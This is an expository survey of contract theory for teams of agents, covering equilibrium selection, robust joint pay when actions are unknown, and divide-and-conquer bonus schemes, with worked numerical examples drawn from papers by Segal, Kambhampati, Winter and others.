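In supermodular games, the hidden correlation does not matter. Morris and Ui prove that if a prediction maximizes the expected potential, replacing each player's behaviour with the highest action he might take given his information produces an ordinary equilibrium that also maximizes it. The same holds for the lowest actions. If only one ordinary equilibrium maximizes the expected potential, the highest and lowest actions must coincide, and that equilibrium is robust. For a team with a potential and private information about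 costs, an analyst can then find the robust prediction without knowing how the agents' information is correlated beyond their beliefs. It remains an open question whether a version of Oyama and Takahashi's result holds for such games.

The robust equilibrium may be neither the largest nor the smallest. In another of Morris and Ui's examples, two players decide whether to invest. The state is a whole number n ≥ 0, and each player learns only that it is one of two neighbouring numbers, except that player 1 recognizes state 0. For one choice of parameters, state n has probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. Each player gets 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ if both invest, loses 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ if he invests alone, and gets nothing if he does not invest. There are three pure equilibria. In the largest, both players always invest, and in the smallest, neither ever does. In the third, which is the robust one, both invest in states 0 to 5, only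 player 1 invests in state 6, and neither invests in higher states.

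## Contracts judged by the principal's preferred equilibrium

Contract models that assume the agents play the principal's preferred equilibrium do not need a theory of the agents' beliefs. The principal only has to check that the actions she wants form an equilibrium.

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) uses this convention in a general model of one principal and many agents. The principal publicly offers each agent a trade and a payment, and the agents accept or reject simultaneously. Each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. In the principal's preferred equilibrium, everyone accepts, and each agent is indifferent between accepting and being the only one to refuse. If an agent strictly preferred to accept, the principal could offer him slightly worse terms. Her profit is therefore the total surplus minus the sum of what each agent would get as the only one to refuse.

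The principal therefore gains by making refusal less attractive, even if this somewhat reduces the total surplus. When a raider who would improve a firm tries to buy its shares, shareholders who keep theirs benefit when others sell, so the raider tends to buy too few. A monopolist who signs customers to exclusive contracts tends to sign too many, because each signature makes a rival less likely to enter the market, which hurts customers who refuse to sign. Segal notes that the agents may prefer a different equilibrium from the principal, but that these results also hold if they play the one they prefer.

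### The price of effort under the optimistic convention

The same accounting applies to the team of four identical agents. An agent gains nothing by refusing the contract, since a bonus costs him nothing, but he can shirk while his three colleagues work. At 2.5, the lowest bonus for which "all work" is an equilibrium, each agent expects a payoff of 1 whether he works or shirks. When all work, the total surplus is 0.80 × 60 − 4 = 44, of which the agents keep 4 and the principal makes 40.

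She could also offer bonuses to only some of the agents. Whichever agents she chooses, the cheapest bonus leaves each one indifferent between working and not working when the others she pays are working.

| Agents with a bonus | Bonus for each | Total bonuses | Profit if they all work | Profit if all shirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 18 | 2.25 |
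| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 2.5 |

The principal promises less in total as more agents work, because each agent's effort adds more to the chance of success when his colleagues also work. The largest team is therefore the cheapest to motivate, but only if every member expects all the others to work.

How optimistic the principal must be to offer bonuses of 2.5 depends on the alternative. If she offers nothing, she expects a profit of 3, so bonuses of 2.5 are better as long as the agents all work with a probability of at least 1.4%. Bonuses just above 16/3 are a more demanding comparison. At that level, "all work" maximizes the potential and her profit is almost 31. If she is sure that the agents would all work at the higher bonus, she should offer 2.5 only if she thinks the probability that they would also all work at 2.5 is at least 76%.

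When costs differ, the cheapest bonuses that make "all work" an equilibrium are proportional to those costs. In the team with costs of 0.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 5, these bonuses are 1, 3.75, 4.75 and 12.5, and the profit when all work is 30.4. The best equal bonus yielded a profit of only 8.8, even in the largest equilibrium.

### A principal who does not know every action

These calculations require the principal to know exactly what her agents can do. A sales manager, for instance, knows that her staff can follow the company's script, but they may have found easier ways to sell she doesn't know about. Kambhampati asks which contract she should offer in that case.

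The model has two agents with separate tasks. Each success is worth 1 to the principal and each failure is worth 0. An action consists of a cost c and a probability of success p. Neither agent can affect the other's task, and their results are statistically independent given their actions. Both have the same set of actions. The principal knows some of these actions. Each known action has a positive cost, and at least one has p greater than c. The true set may include any finite number of others.

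A contract consists of four nonnegative payments: w₁₁ if both agents succeed, w₁₀ if only the agent succeeds, w₀₁ if only his colleague succeeds, and w₀₀ if both fail. Pay is independent if the colleague's success does not affect it, joint if the colleague's success raises it, and relative if the colleague's success lowers it.

The principal assumes the worst about which actions the agents can take, but assumes they will play the Nash equilibrium she prefers. For each possible set of actions, she computes her expected profit in that equilibrium. The contract's guarantee is the lowest of these profits, or the limit they approach if there is no lowest.

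In the running example, the principal knows of one action, "work", which always succeeds and costs 1/4. If she were sure the agents' only alternative was to do nothing, she could pay 1/4 for each success and keep 3/4.

### Independent and relative pay

Suppose she pays w for an agent's own success, whatever his colleague does. He can get w − 1/4 by working, so he never chooses an action that gives him less. Any action he does choose must therefore satisfy pw ≥ w − 1/4, or

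p ≥ 1 − 1/(4w).

The worst case is a free action that succeeds with a probability just above this bound. An action that always failed would do no harm, because the agent would rather work and earn w − 1/4. The principal's guarantee per agent is

(1 − 1/(4w)) · (1 − w),

which is highest at w = 1/2. The agent then succeeds half the time and she keeps half of each success, so her guarantee is 1/4. Gabriel Carroll had derived this formula for a single agent in 2015. With a known action of cost c₀ and success probability p₀, the best wage is √(c₀/p₀) and the guarantee is (√p₀ − √c₀)².

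Relative pay cannot improve on this. Suppose the principal pays 3/4 to an agent who succeeds alone and 1/4 to each if both succeed, and the agents have a free action that succeeds with probability just above 1/2. If one agent takes it, the other expects about 1/2 if he succeeds, so working would bring him 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and the free action slightly more. If his colleague works, a success pays only 1/4 and he has even less reason to work. Both agents therefore take the free action, and the principal again gets about 1/4 per agent.

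Kambhampati shows that this holds for every relative contract. For each one, there is a free action that both agents prefer to working, and when they take it, the principal earns no more than the best independent wage would guarantee her.

She also has no reason to reward an agent for his colleague's success when he fails himself. If a contract gives each agent a fixed share of every success, including his colleague's, the pay for his colleague's success doesn't affect his behaviour, because he cannot influence his colleague's task. The principal would do better to keep that money. A longer argument rules out the other ways of paying for failure. This leaves only joint contracts with w₁₁ > w₁₀ and no pay for failure.

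### Why joint pay makes the game supermodular

If an agent's colleague succeeds with probability q, the agent can expect an average payment for his own success of

q · w₁₁ + (1 − q) · w₁₀.

His gain from replacing an action (c′, p′) with a more productive one (c, p) is therefore

(p − p′) · [q · w₁₁ + (1 − q) · w₁₀] − (c − c′).

Under joint pay the term in square brackets rises with q, so the gain never falls when the colleague becomes more productive. If we rank actions by their probability of success and break ties in favor of the lower-cost action, every game that a joint contract creates is supermodular. By Theorem 5, best-response iteration starting from the highest actions then finds the largest equilibrium. The two agents are identical, so they take the same action in that equilibrium.

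Suppose the principal keeps the wage of 1/2 but pays it only if both agents succeed. An agent whose colleague works faces the same incentives as before, because the colleague always succeeds. If the agents have one additional action, it must again succeed with a probability above 1/2 to tempt them. But when both take it, each success earns an agent only about 1/4 on average, since his colleague fails half the time. The principal's profit per agent is then 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, compared with 1/4 under independent pay, because she pays less when the agents are less productive than she hoped.

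### How the agents undercut each other

Joint pay has a weakness when there are two unknown actions. Suppose each agent can take either an action that costs 1/8 and succeeds with probability just above 3/4, or a free action that succeeds with probability just above 5/12.

1. Both start by working. Given a colleague who works, a success is worth 1/2 to each agent. Work yields 1/2 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, the cheap action yields slightly more, and the free action yields only about 0.21. Both switch to the cheap action.
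2. A success is now worth only about 3/8, because the colleague may fail. The cheap action yields about 3/4 × 3/8 − 1/8 = 5/32, and the free action yields slightly more. Both switch to the free action.
3. A success is now worth about 5/24, which makes costly effort even less attractive. Neither agent wants to change, so this is the largest equilibrium.

The free action would not tempt an agent whose colleague worked, but it becomes attractive once the cheap action has made the colleague less reliable. Adding more intermediate actions makes the problem worse. The results below are for n additional actions with evenly spaced costs, each just productive enough to tempt an agent away from the one above it.

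| Additional actions | Probability of success | Principal's profit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.330 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.281 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.242 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

With seven such actions, the contract is already worse than independent pay. Each of these games has only one equilibrium, so assuming that the agents play the principal's preferred equilibrium doesn't help her.

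### The limit and the best bonus

As the steps become smaller, the path approaches a smooth curve. Let t be the amount of cost the agents have saved compared with the known action, and p(t) their probability of success at that point. To tempt an agent whose colleague succeeds with probability p, an action that saves a little more cost can lower his own probability by at most the saving divided by his average payment for a success. In the limit,

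p′(t) = −1 / [p · w₁₁ + (1 − p) · w₁₀], with p(0) = p₀.

The agents can save at most c₀, so the lowest possible probability is p(c₀), unless the curve reaches zero first. With a payment of 1/2 only for joint success, the equation becomes p′ = −2/p. The solution is p² = 1 − 4t, so p reaches zero exactly when the agents have saved the whole cost of 1/4.

No finite set of actions can push the largest equilibrium below this curve. A less reliable colleague makes success worth less, so the curve falls more and more steeply and lies below each of its tangents. A best response that saves some cost can at worst move an agent along the tangent, which keeps him on or above the curve. By induction, every path of best responses that starts at the known action stays on or above the curve. If the agents have a more productive action than any the principal knows, the path starts higher, and Kambhampati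 shows that it still cannot end below the lowest point of the curve. If she knows several actions, the relevant curve is the one that ends highest.

To solve the equation in general, multiply both sides by the average payment and integrate from t = 0 to t = c₀. Writing d for w₁₁ − w₁₀ and p̄ for the final probability, we get

½d · p̄² + w₁₀ · p̄ = ½d · p₀² + w₁₀ · p₀ − c₀.

This is a quadratic equation in p̄, and its positive solution is

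p̄ = (√(W² − 2c₀d) − w₁₀) / d,

where W = p₀w₁₁ + (1 − p₀)w₁₀ is the average payment for a success when the colleague takes the known action.

In the example, with a payment of w for joint success and nothing otherwise, p̄ is √(1 − 1/(2w)). The principal's profit per agent at p̄ is p̄(1 − wp̄). If both agents always succeed, her profit per agent is 1 − w. Her guarantee is the lower of these two profits.

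| Payment for joint success | Lowest success probability | Profit at that probability | Profit if both always succeed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.308 | 0.40 | 0.308 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.335 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.327 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best payment is 2/3, which guarantees the principal 1/3 per agent, compared with 1/4 under independent pay. This payment is higher than the independent wage of 1/2 because the principal has to slow the undercutting.

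Joint pay beats independent pay for every known technology that satisfies the model's assumptions. Kambhampati proves this by starting from the best independent wage w*, lowering w₁₀ by ε, and raising w₁₁ just enough to keep an agent's average payment the same when his colleague takes the known action. Undercutting then reduces the principal's guarantee by about ½p₀w*(1 − w*)ε, but the lower payments in the bad equilibrium increase it by about twice as much. In the example, the net gain is about ε/8. With w₁₀ = 0.4 and w₁₁ = 0.5, her guarantee rises from 0.25 to 0.261.

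In Kambhampati's numerical calculations, the best contract pays only for joint success when the known action produces a large surplus p₀ − c₀, and adds a smaller payment for succeeding alone when the surplus is small. The model requires both agents to have the same contract, but unequal independent wages sometimes do better, for example if work costs 3/4 instead of 1/4.

### What if the principal has a probability in mind?

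If the principal knows the agents' actions, standard theory recommends independent pay in this setting because one agent's result carries no information about the other's effort. The case for joint pay therefore depends on her not knowing those actions, though she need not assume the worst.

Suppose the agents can always do nothing, at no cost and with no chance of success, or work as before. With probability 0.1 they also have a free action that succeeds half the time. The best independent wage is 1/4, which earns the principal (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) × 3/4 = 0.7125 per agent. If she pays 1/4 only for joint success, she expects 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 × 7/8 ≈ 0.719. This small gain depends on the agents playing her preferred equilibrium. Under the joint contract, "both do nothing" is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose colleague does nothing has no reason to work. Under the independent contract,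 an agent's choice doesn't depend on his colleague.

### How much the guarantee depends on the equilibrium

The principal's preferred equilibrium is not always the largest one. Suppose she pays each agent 2/3 if both succeed. If only one succeeds, the principal gets 1 and pays nothing. If both do, she gets 2 and pays 4/3, which leaves her 2/3. She therefore wants an agent to be more productive only if his colleague succeeds with a probability below 3/4.

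Suppose each agent can work or take a free action that succeeds with probability 0.6. It is an equilibrium for both to work, since each gets 0.417 and would get 0.4 by switching. It is also an equilibrium for both to take the free action, since each gets 0.24 and would get 0.15 by switching. The principal makes 1/3 per agent when both work and 0.36 when both take the free action, so she prefers the smaller equilibrium, while the agents prefer the larger.

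The principal is guaranteed a profit of at least 1/3 per agent even if the agents always play the largest equilibrium instead of the one she prefers. In the largest equilibrium, both agents succeed with the same probability p, which lies between 1/2 and 1, and her profit per agent is p − ⅔p². This equals 1/3 at both ends of the range and is higher in between.

This is also why the result still holds under the more cautious assumption in Kambhampati's 2021 draft, that the agents play the principal's least favourite equilibrium among the Pareto-efficient ones. Under joint pay with no reward for failure, an agent who might succeed gains whenever his colleague becomes more productive. The largest equilibrium is then the only Pareto-efficient one, by the argument of Theorem 7. The later working paper proves that the best contract still cannot be linear or independent under the more cautious assumption.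 It leaves open whether the best contract must be joint, because paying for a colleague's success could change which equilibria are efficient.

The contract fails without the restriction to efficient equilibria. If the agents have a free action that never succeeds, both taking it is an equilibrium under the payment for joint success, because an agent earns nothing by working when the other is certain to fail. The principal's profit in that equilibrium is zero.

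*Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024), the later version published in *Theoretical Economics*, addresses this problem. It covers any number of agents, who may have different actions, and proves that some joint contract does at least as well in every equilibrium as the best independent one. This contract pays each agent a base share of his own output and a bonus that grows with his colleagues' average output.

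In the example, payments of 0.4 for succeeding alone and 0.6 for joint success have this property. Even if an agent is sure that his colleague will fail, a success pays 0.4, so he won't choose an action that succeeds with a probability below 1 − 0.25/0.4 = 0.375. His colleague can work this out and so expects at least 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.475 for a success, which raises the bound to 0.474. The next round raises it to 0.495, and the bounds converge to 1/2. This is best-response iteration from the bottom, applied to the worst possible set of actions. When both agents succeed with probability 1/2, the average payment for a success is also 1/2, so the principal still gets 1/4.

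| Contract | Payment for succeeding alone | Payment for joint success | Guarantee in her preferred equilibrium | Guarantee in the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best independent pay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moderate joint pay | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.269 | 0.25 |
| Joint success only | 0 | 2/3 | 0.333 | 0 |

The moderate contract seems the better choice for a principal with any serious doubt about which equilibrium the agents will play. It gives up most of the gain from joint pay, but it has no downside compared with independent pay. The published version also shows that a contract of this kind beats independent pay for a principal who gives weight to both the best and the worst equilibrium, however little the best one gets. Its proof that the best contract must be joint covers only two agents with the same actions and two possible results, and it assumes that the agents play the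 principal's preferred equilibrium.

Joint pay for independent work exists in practice. Kambhampati cites a 2003 study by Rees, Zax and Herries of 3,795 salespeople who worked alone at one company. For 3,287 of them, pay depended on group sales as well as their own. The study could not rule out peer pressure or concern for colleagues as reasons why their sales were related, so it does not show that the company was protecting itself against unknown actions.

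Combining pessimism about actions with optimism about equilibria raises a deeper difficulty. The agents know what they can do, so the principal could ask them. If she pays nothing when their reports differ, telling the truth is an equilibrium, and she can then choose the ideal contract for the actions they report. Under the optimistic convention, she would do as well as if she had known the actions herself. Kambhampati excludes such schemes on the ground that the principal wants one contract for all circumstances. That describes many firms reasonably well, but it makes the results depend on a restriction on contracts as well as on the choice of equilibrium.

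### When agents can affect each other's work

In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) drop the assumption that the tasks are independent. Their principal knows some of the agents' actions and considers possible any game that includes them, so an agent's unknown actions may help or harm a colleague. They find that a linear contract, which gives each agent a fixed share of the team's total output, has the best guarantee.

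The 2017 draft of *Robust Incentives for Teams*, by Dai and Toikka, uses a tournament to show how a contract can fail. The agent with the higher output wins a bonus, and the two share it if they tie. Each agent might also have a free action that wins against any action the principal knows, perhaps by taking credit for his colleague's work. The only equilibrium is then for both agents to take this action, in which case they produce nothing and the principal still pays the bonus.

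Independent pay has the same weakness. Suppose each agent in the running example gets 1/2 for his own success and has a free action that ruins his colleague's task. If only one agent takes it, he succeeds and his colleague fails. If both take it, both fail. Taking it is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both take it and the principal ends up with nothing.

Contracts avoid this problem if they align the agents' interests, so that whatever raises one agent's pay raises the others' in proportion. Linear contracts also align the agents' interests with the principal's, because their pay rises only when her profit does.

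We can use a potential to find the guarantee of a linear contract. If each agent receives a share α of total output, dividing his payoff by α gives total output minus his cost divided by α. The game therefore has a weighted potential, equal to expected total output minus the agents' total cost divided by α. When both agents work, the potential is 2 − 2 × 0.25/α = 2 − 0.5/α, so it is at least this large in any equilibrium that maximizes it. Total output is at least as large as the potential, because costs are not negative, and the principal keeps a fraction 1 − 2α of that output. Her guarantee is highest when α is about 0.35, where output is at least about 0.59 and her profit is at least about 0.17.

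| Contract for each agent | Total guarantee if tasks are independent | Total guarantee if any game is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for his own success | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2/3 for joint success only | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 35% of total output | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The two joint contracts have almost the same guarantee in the last column, 0.167 and 0.172. But if the principal knows that the agents cannot affect each other's tasks, the bonus for joint success guarantees her almost four times as much as the linear contract. The choice between them here depends more on what she knows about how her agents' work is connected than on the exact size of the payments.

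Dai and Toikka also assume that the agents play the principal's preferred equilibrium. They report essentially the same results if the agents play the Pareto-efficient equilibrium she likes least, although a best contract may then exist only as a limit.

Free riding still limits linear contracts, which can have a positive guarantee only if the known actions are productive enough. In the example, each agent's share must exceed the cost of work and the shares must add up to less than 1, so no contract has a positive guarantee if work costs each agent 1/2 or more. Yet the team would produce a surplus at any cost below 1. A principal who judges contracts by their guarantee across all possible games would therefore decline to form some teams that would be profitable if she knew what their members could do.

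## Public contracts that guarantee effort in every equilibrium

Contract theorists have worried since at least 1984 that agents may settle on an equilibrium the principal did not intend. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) traces this worry to papers published that year by Mookherjee and by Demski and Sappington. When a principal contracts with several risk-averse agents, the contract that would be best if they all did as she intended typically has other equilibria, and the agents may prefer one of those.

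Relative pay is a simple example. Suppose two salespeople have the same luck, so they sell equal amounts if both work or both shirk, while one who works always outsells one who shirks. Effort costs 1, and each is paid 1 unless his colleague outsells him. "Both work" is an equilibrium if we again assume that an indifferent agent works. "Both shirk" is also an equilibrium, and the salespeople prefer it, because their sales are still equal and each is paid 1 without effort.

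One remedy, which Glover credits to Demski and Sappington, is to make obedience a dominant strategy. Here the principal could pay 2 to a salesperson who outsells his colleague. Each would then work even if he expected the other to shirk. The prize costs her nothing when both work, because neither outsells the other.

The principal of the four-agent team cannot do this, since she sees only whether the whole project succeeds. She also faces a different danger, that each agent will shirk because he doubts that the others will work, even though all of them would prefer "all work".

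### Why only the smallest equilibrium matters

To guarantee that everyone works, the principal has to eliminate every other equilibrium. Best-response iteration from the lowest effort levels stops at the smallest equilibrium, so everyone working is the only equilibrium exactly when the iteration ends with everyone working.

By Theorem 5, a contract that passes this test also makes work each agent's only rationalizable action. The principal needs to assume only that the agents are rational and know this about each other, not that they predict one another correctly.

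Without complementarity, making work the only rationalizable action can cost more than making "all work" the only Nash equilibrium. *Unique Implementation in Team Production* (Wu 2024) gives an example with three workers who each have an effort cost of 1/2. One is a manager who achieves little alone but a lot with a subordinate. Bonuses slightly above 2 for each worker, or just over 6 in total, make "all work" the only Nash equilibrium. To make work the only rationalizable action, the bonuses must total at least 7, because a worker may fear a combination of choices by his colleagues that never occurs in equilibrium.

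### What a principal gains by coordinating her agents

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) compared a principal who can coordinate agents on her preferred equilibrium with one who cannot. As in Segal's 1999 model, the principal makes public offers and can observe what each agent does. Segal also asked what happens if the principal must offer every agent the same contract.

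The answers depend on whether an agent becomes more or less eager to trade when others trade more. If he becomes less eager, the two restrictions have little or no effect. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) shows why for the case where agents either join or stay out. A payment that persuades an agent to join when everyone else has joined is more than enough when fewer have. If he becomes more eager, both restrictions reduce total trade.

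Less trade can be good. Suppose, for example, that a monopolist asks two customers to sign exclusive contracts. A rival will enter only if neither signs, and its entry would be worth 3 to each customer.

| What the monopolist can do | Cheapest way to keep the rival out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the customers | Offer both nothing | 0 |
| Make unequal offers, but not coordinate | Pay one customer 3 | 3 |
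| Neither | Pay both customers 3 | 6 |

A monopolist who can coordinate her two customers pays them nothing to exclude a rival, because a customer who expects the other to sign loses nothing by signing too. If she cannot coordinate them, she has to compensate at least one of them for giving up the rival's entry. If she must also make equal offers, she compensates both, and her total payment equals their total loss. This is the only case in which she excludes the rival exactly when her gain exceeds their loss. Segal finds that both restrictions typically reduce inefficiency, with some exceptions.

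### Winter's contract for the team

Winter applied the same reasoning to hidden effort. We can find the cheapest guarantee for the team of four by checking what would stop each profile from being an equilibrium.

For "all shirk" not to be an equilibrium, at least one agent must want to work even though nobody else does. Working alone adds 0.05 to the chance of success and costs 1, so his bonus must be at least 1/0.05 = 20. If only he works, a second agent must want to join him. The second agent's effort adds 0.10, so his bonus must be at least 1/0.10 = 10. With two at work, a third agent must want to join, and with three, the fourth must.

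| Place in the ranking | Colleagues the agent can count on | His effect on the chance of success | Bonus | His expected payoff when all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1 |

Each bonus has to be slightly higher to make the agent strictly prefer work. Every contract that guarantees full effort must pay at least this much to the agents in some order, so none is cheaper. The bonuses add up to 37.5, and the principal's expected payoff is 0.80 × (60 − 37.5) = 18.

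This is a divide-and-conquer contract. The first agent in the ranking works whatever the others do. The second knows this and works too, and so on down the ranking. Halac's lecture gives the general result for supermodular games in which each agent chooses whether to take an action. Every contract built on such a ranking provides the guarantee, and any other contract that does so costs at least as much as one of these.

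The principal would earn less by guaranteeing effort from only part of the team. Her expected profit would be 4, 6 or 10 if she paid one, two or three agents in the same way, and 3 if she offered nothing.

### Why identical agents get unequal pay

When everyone works, each agent's effort matters equally, since the chance of success would fall by 0.40 if any one of them stopped. Yet the agent in first place gets eight times the bonus of the agent in last place. He gets more because he has to be willing to work even with no confidence that his colleagues will. His effort reassures the others, so the principal can pay them less. Equal bonuses would have to be 20 each, for a total of 80, which is more than the project's value of 60.

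When the agents are identical, the principal doesn't care which comes first, but small differences between them can determine the order. Winter gives an example with three tasks, all of which must succeed. An agent who works always completes his task, and one who shirks completes it with probability 1/2. If effort costs the three agents 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the cheapest bonuses that guarantee effort are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, respectively. An employer would struggle to justify such unequal bonuses by such small differences between the agents.

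The agent with the lowest cost comes first because the first place requires the largest bonus relative to cost. In the team with costs of 0.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 5, each agent's bonus is their cost multiplied by 20 in first place, 10 in second, 5 in third and 2.5 in fourth. In order of rising cost, the agents get 8, 15, 9.5 and 12.5, a total of 45. The principal's profit is 0.80 × (60 − 45) = 12, whereas with equal bonuses she could guarantee herself no more than 3. Ranking the agents in the opposite order would raise the total bonuses to 127.5.

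Winter proves that every optimal contract gives all the agents different bonuses if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Equal pay is optimal when the last worker adds no more than any earlier one. In the reversed technology introduced earlier, where successive workers add 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the principal earns her highest expected profit, 32.5, by offering two agents bonuses of 5 each. Each agent is willing to work if the other does and more willing if the other does not, so guaranteeing effort in every equilibrium costs the principal nothing extra.

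Wu has an example between these cases. Three interchangeable workers each have an effort cost of 1/2. The first to work adds 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/3, because two people who disagree get stuck and a third breaks the tie. If each is offered a bonus of 3/2, it is an equilibrium for all three to work, but also for any one of them to work alone. The cheapest bonuses that guarantee everyone works are 3 for two workers and 3/2 for the other, so two of the three get equal pay.

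Winter's theory therefore predicts more unequal pay among people whose efforts complement one another than among people who can replace one another. He suggests this may explain large gaps in bonuses among a firm's top managers. Differences in talent or bargaining power could also explain the gaps.

### Agents who matter differently to one another

In the team, an agent cares only about how many colleagues work. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) studies a principal who wants several agents to join a project when each cares who else joins. She can observe who joins and pay them for joining.

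Suppose a landlord wants three stores to open in a new mall. Each could earn 10 elsewhere, and each gains from the customers the others attract.

| Store | Gain from the department store | Gain from the shoe shop | Gain from the café | Payment if the landlord can coordinate them | Payment that guarantees opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department store | – | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Shoe shop | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | 6 |
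| Café | 6 | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |

If the landlord can coordinate the stores, she deducts all of a store's gains from its payment and pays 13 in total. If she can't, she must rank them and can deduct only the gains from stores that rank higher. Bernstein and Winter find the cheapest ranking with a tournament between every pair of agents, in which the agent who benefits the other more wins and ranks higher. The department store beats both shops, and the shoe shop beats the café, so the landlord pays 10, 6 and 1, or 17 in total.

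In each pair of stores, the landlord can deduct only one of the two gains, and the tournament selects the larger. The guarantee therefore costs her the smaller gain in each pair, a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. It would cost her nothing if only one store in each pair gained from the other, and half of the gains if both stores gained equally from each other. A landlord who needs a guarantee should look for tenants whose gains from one another are lopsided.

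The tournament may contain a cycle, in which the shoe shop beats the café, the café beats a bookshop, and the bookshop beats the shoe shop. Any ranking then contradicts at least one result, and the principal chooses the ranking that loses her the least money. Bernstein and Winter point out that Condorcet proposed a similar method in 1785 for ranking candidates in an election.

They also cite a 2005 study by Gould and colleagues of shopping malls in the United States. Large anchor stores, which attract most of the customers, occupied over 58% of the leasable space but paid only 10% of the rent. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that landlords were paying for a guarantee. In the example, the department store gets the best terms even from a landlord who can coordinate the stores, because it gains little from the other stores.

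An agent's size can also determine his rank. Halac describes a firm that wants to raise 10 from one investor and 20 from another. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to the total raised divided by 30, and the investors could earn 10% elsewhere. If each were sure that the other would invest, a return of 10% would be enough for both, at a cost of 3. To guarantee that both invest, the firm has to offer one of them a return high enough to compensate him for investing alone, which is 15% for the large investor and 30% for the small one. Putting the large investor first costs 4 in total and putting the small one first costs 5, so the large investor gets the higher return.

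### What the guarantee costs

The main objection to these contracts is that they overpay, since much smaller bonuses get full effort from agents who expect one another to work.

Suppose the agents either all work or all shirk. The guarantee is worth its price if the probability that they would all work without it is low enough. Bonuses of 2.5 bring the principal 40 if the agents work and 2.5 if they shirk, which is better on average than the guarantee's certain 18 if the probability that they work is above 41%. Bonuses of about 16/3, the threshold under potential maximization, bring her about 31 or 2, so the probability has to be above 55%. Bonuses of 2.5 would therefore be better than the guarantee if the agents were as likely to work as to shirk, but that is hard to believe at 2.5, because an agent with any doubt that a colleague will work does better to shirk.

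A principal who insists on a guarantee also gives up worthwhile projects. If success were worth less than 40 to her, rather than 60, she would earn the most by offering nothing. If agents always played her favourite equilibrium, she would pay for full effort whenever success was worth more than about 10.7. When success is worth between about 10.7 and 40, insisting on a guarantee leaves the agents worse off too.

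Winter shows that the guarantee can be cheap when groups of agents can jointly change their actions. Equal bonuses of 2.5 are then enough, because a shirking team would agree to work. Bernstein and Winter reply that the principal usually cannot count on such coordination, and they cite laboratory evidence that sceptical groups get stuck at the bad equilibrium.

The landlord could avoid the extra cost by promising each store the lower payment, plus compensation for its lost gains if another store failed to open. Every store would then be willing to open whatever the others did, and she would still pay only 13 in total. Bernstein and Winter report no evidence of such clauses in Gould and colleagues' data on more than 2,500 stores. They suggest the complexity of these contracts as a possible reason.

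### One contract for many beliefs

Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, gives a different answer to the charge of overpaying. He shows that, in many settings, a principal would choose a divide-and-conquer contract even if she were much less pessimistic. As in Segal's model, she can observe each agent's action and pay for it directly, and her offers are public. The theorem has three assumptions about the agents' payoffs before any payment:

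- The game has a weighted potential, so when an agent changes his action, his payoff changes by his weight times the change in the potential.
- For any two agents and any actions they might take instead of rejecting their offers, each action either always encourages the other or always discourages it, whatever everyone else does.
- Encouragement carries over, so if one agent's action encourages a second agent's and that encourages a third's, the first agent's action does not discourage the third's.

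These assumptions allow actions to have several dimensions and some of the agents' actions to be substitutes. The contract ranks the agents from the lowest weight to the highest. Each agent gets an offer he is willing to accept if those ranked before him accept, whatever those ranked after him do.

To see why low weights come first, suppose the four team members value success for the sake of their own reputations, and the principal can pay each one a wage for working. Effort still costs 1, and an agent's weight is the value he places on success.

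| Value the agent places on success | Wage if low weights come first | Wage if high weights come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Total | 2.40 | 2.975 |

An agent ranked later can count on more colleagues to work, so his effort contributes more to the project. This larger contribution matters most to the agents who care most about success, so the principal saves the most by ranking them last.

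Chan first finds the cheapest contract for a principal who expects the agents to maximize the potential. This is a linear programme, and the ranked contract solves it. When the weights are equal and all the actions are complements, an example shows why. Suppose every agent values success at 2. As the agents start working one at a time, their net gains before wages are −0.9, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, so the ranked wages add up to 2.5. "All work" has the highest potential only if the wages total at least 2.5, so the principal cannot pay less, although she could divide the same total equally.

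The rest of the proof uses the fact that the ranked contract produces the same actions, and therefore the same profit, whatever the principal believes about equilibrium selection. A belief is more pessimistic than potential maximization if each contract earns her at most what it earns under potential maximization. Under such a belief, no contract can earn her more than the best contract earns under potential maximization, and the ranked contract still earns her exactly that. It is therefore optimal for every such belief, including beliefs that the agents may fail to reach an equilibrium.

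Chan also shows that the result cannot cover any other rule for selecting equilibria without further assumptions. In one game with two agents, the ranked contract is suboptimal under every selection rule that is not more pessimistic than potential maximization. The theorem covers no more than the older results if the principal's interests are exactly opposed to the potential, because potential maximization is then her worst case.

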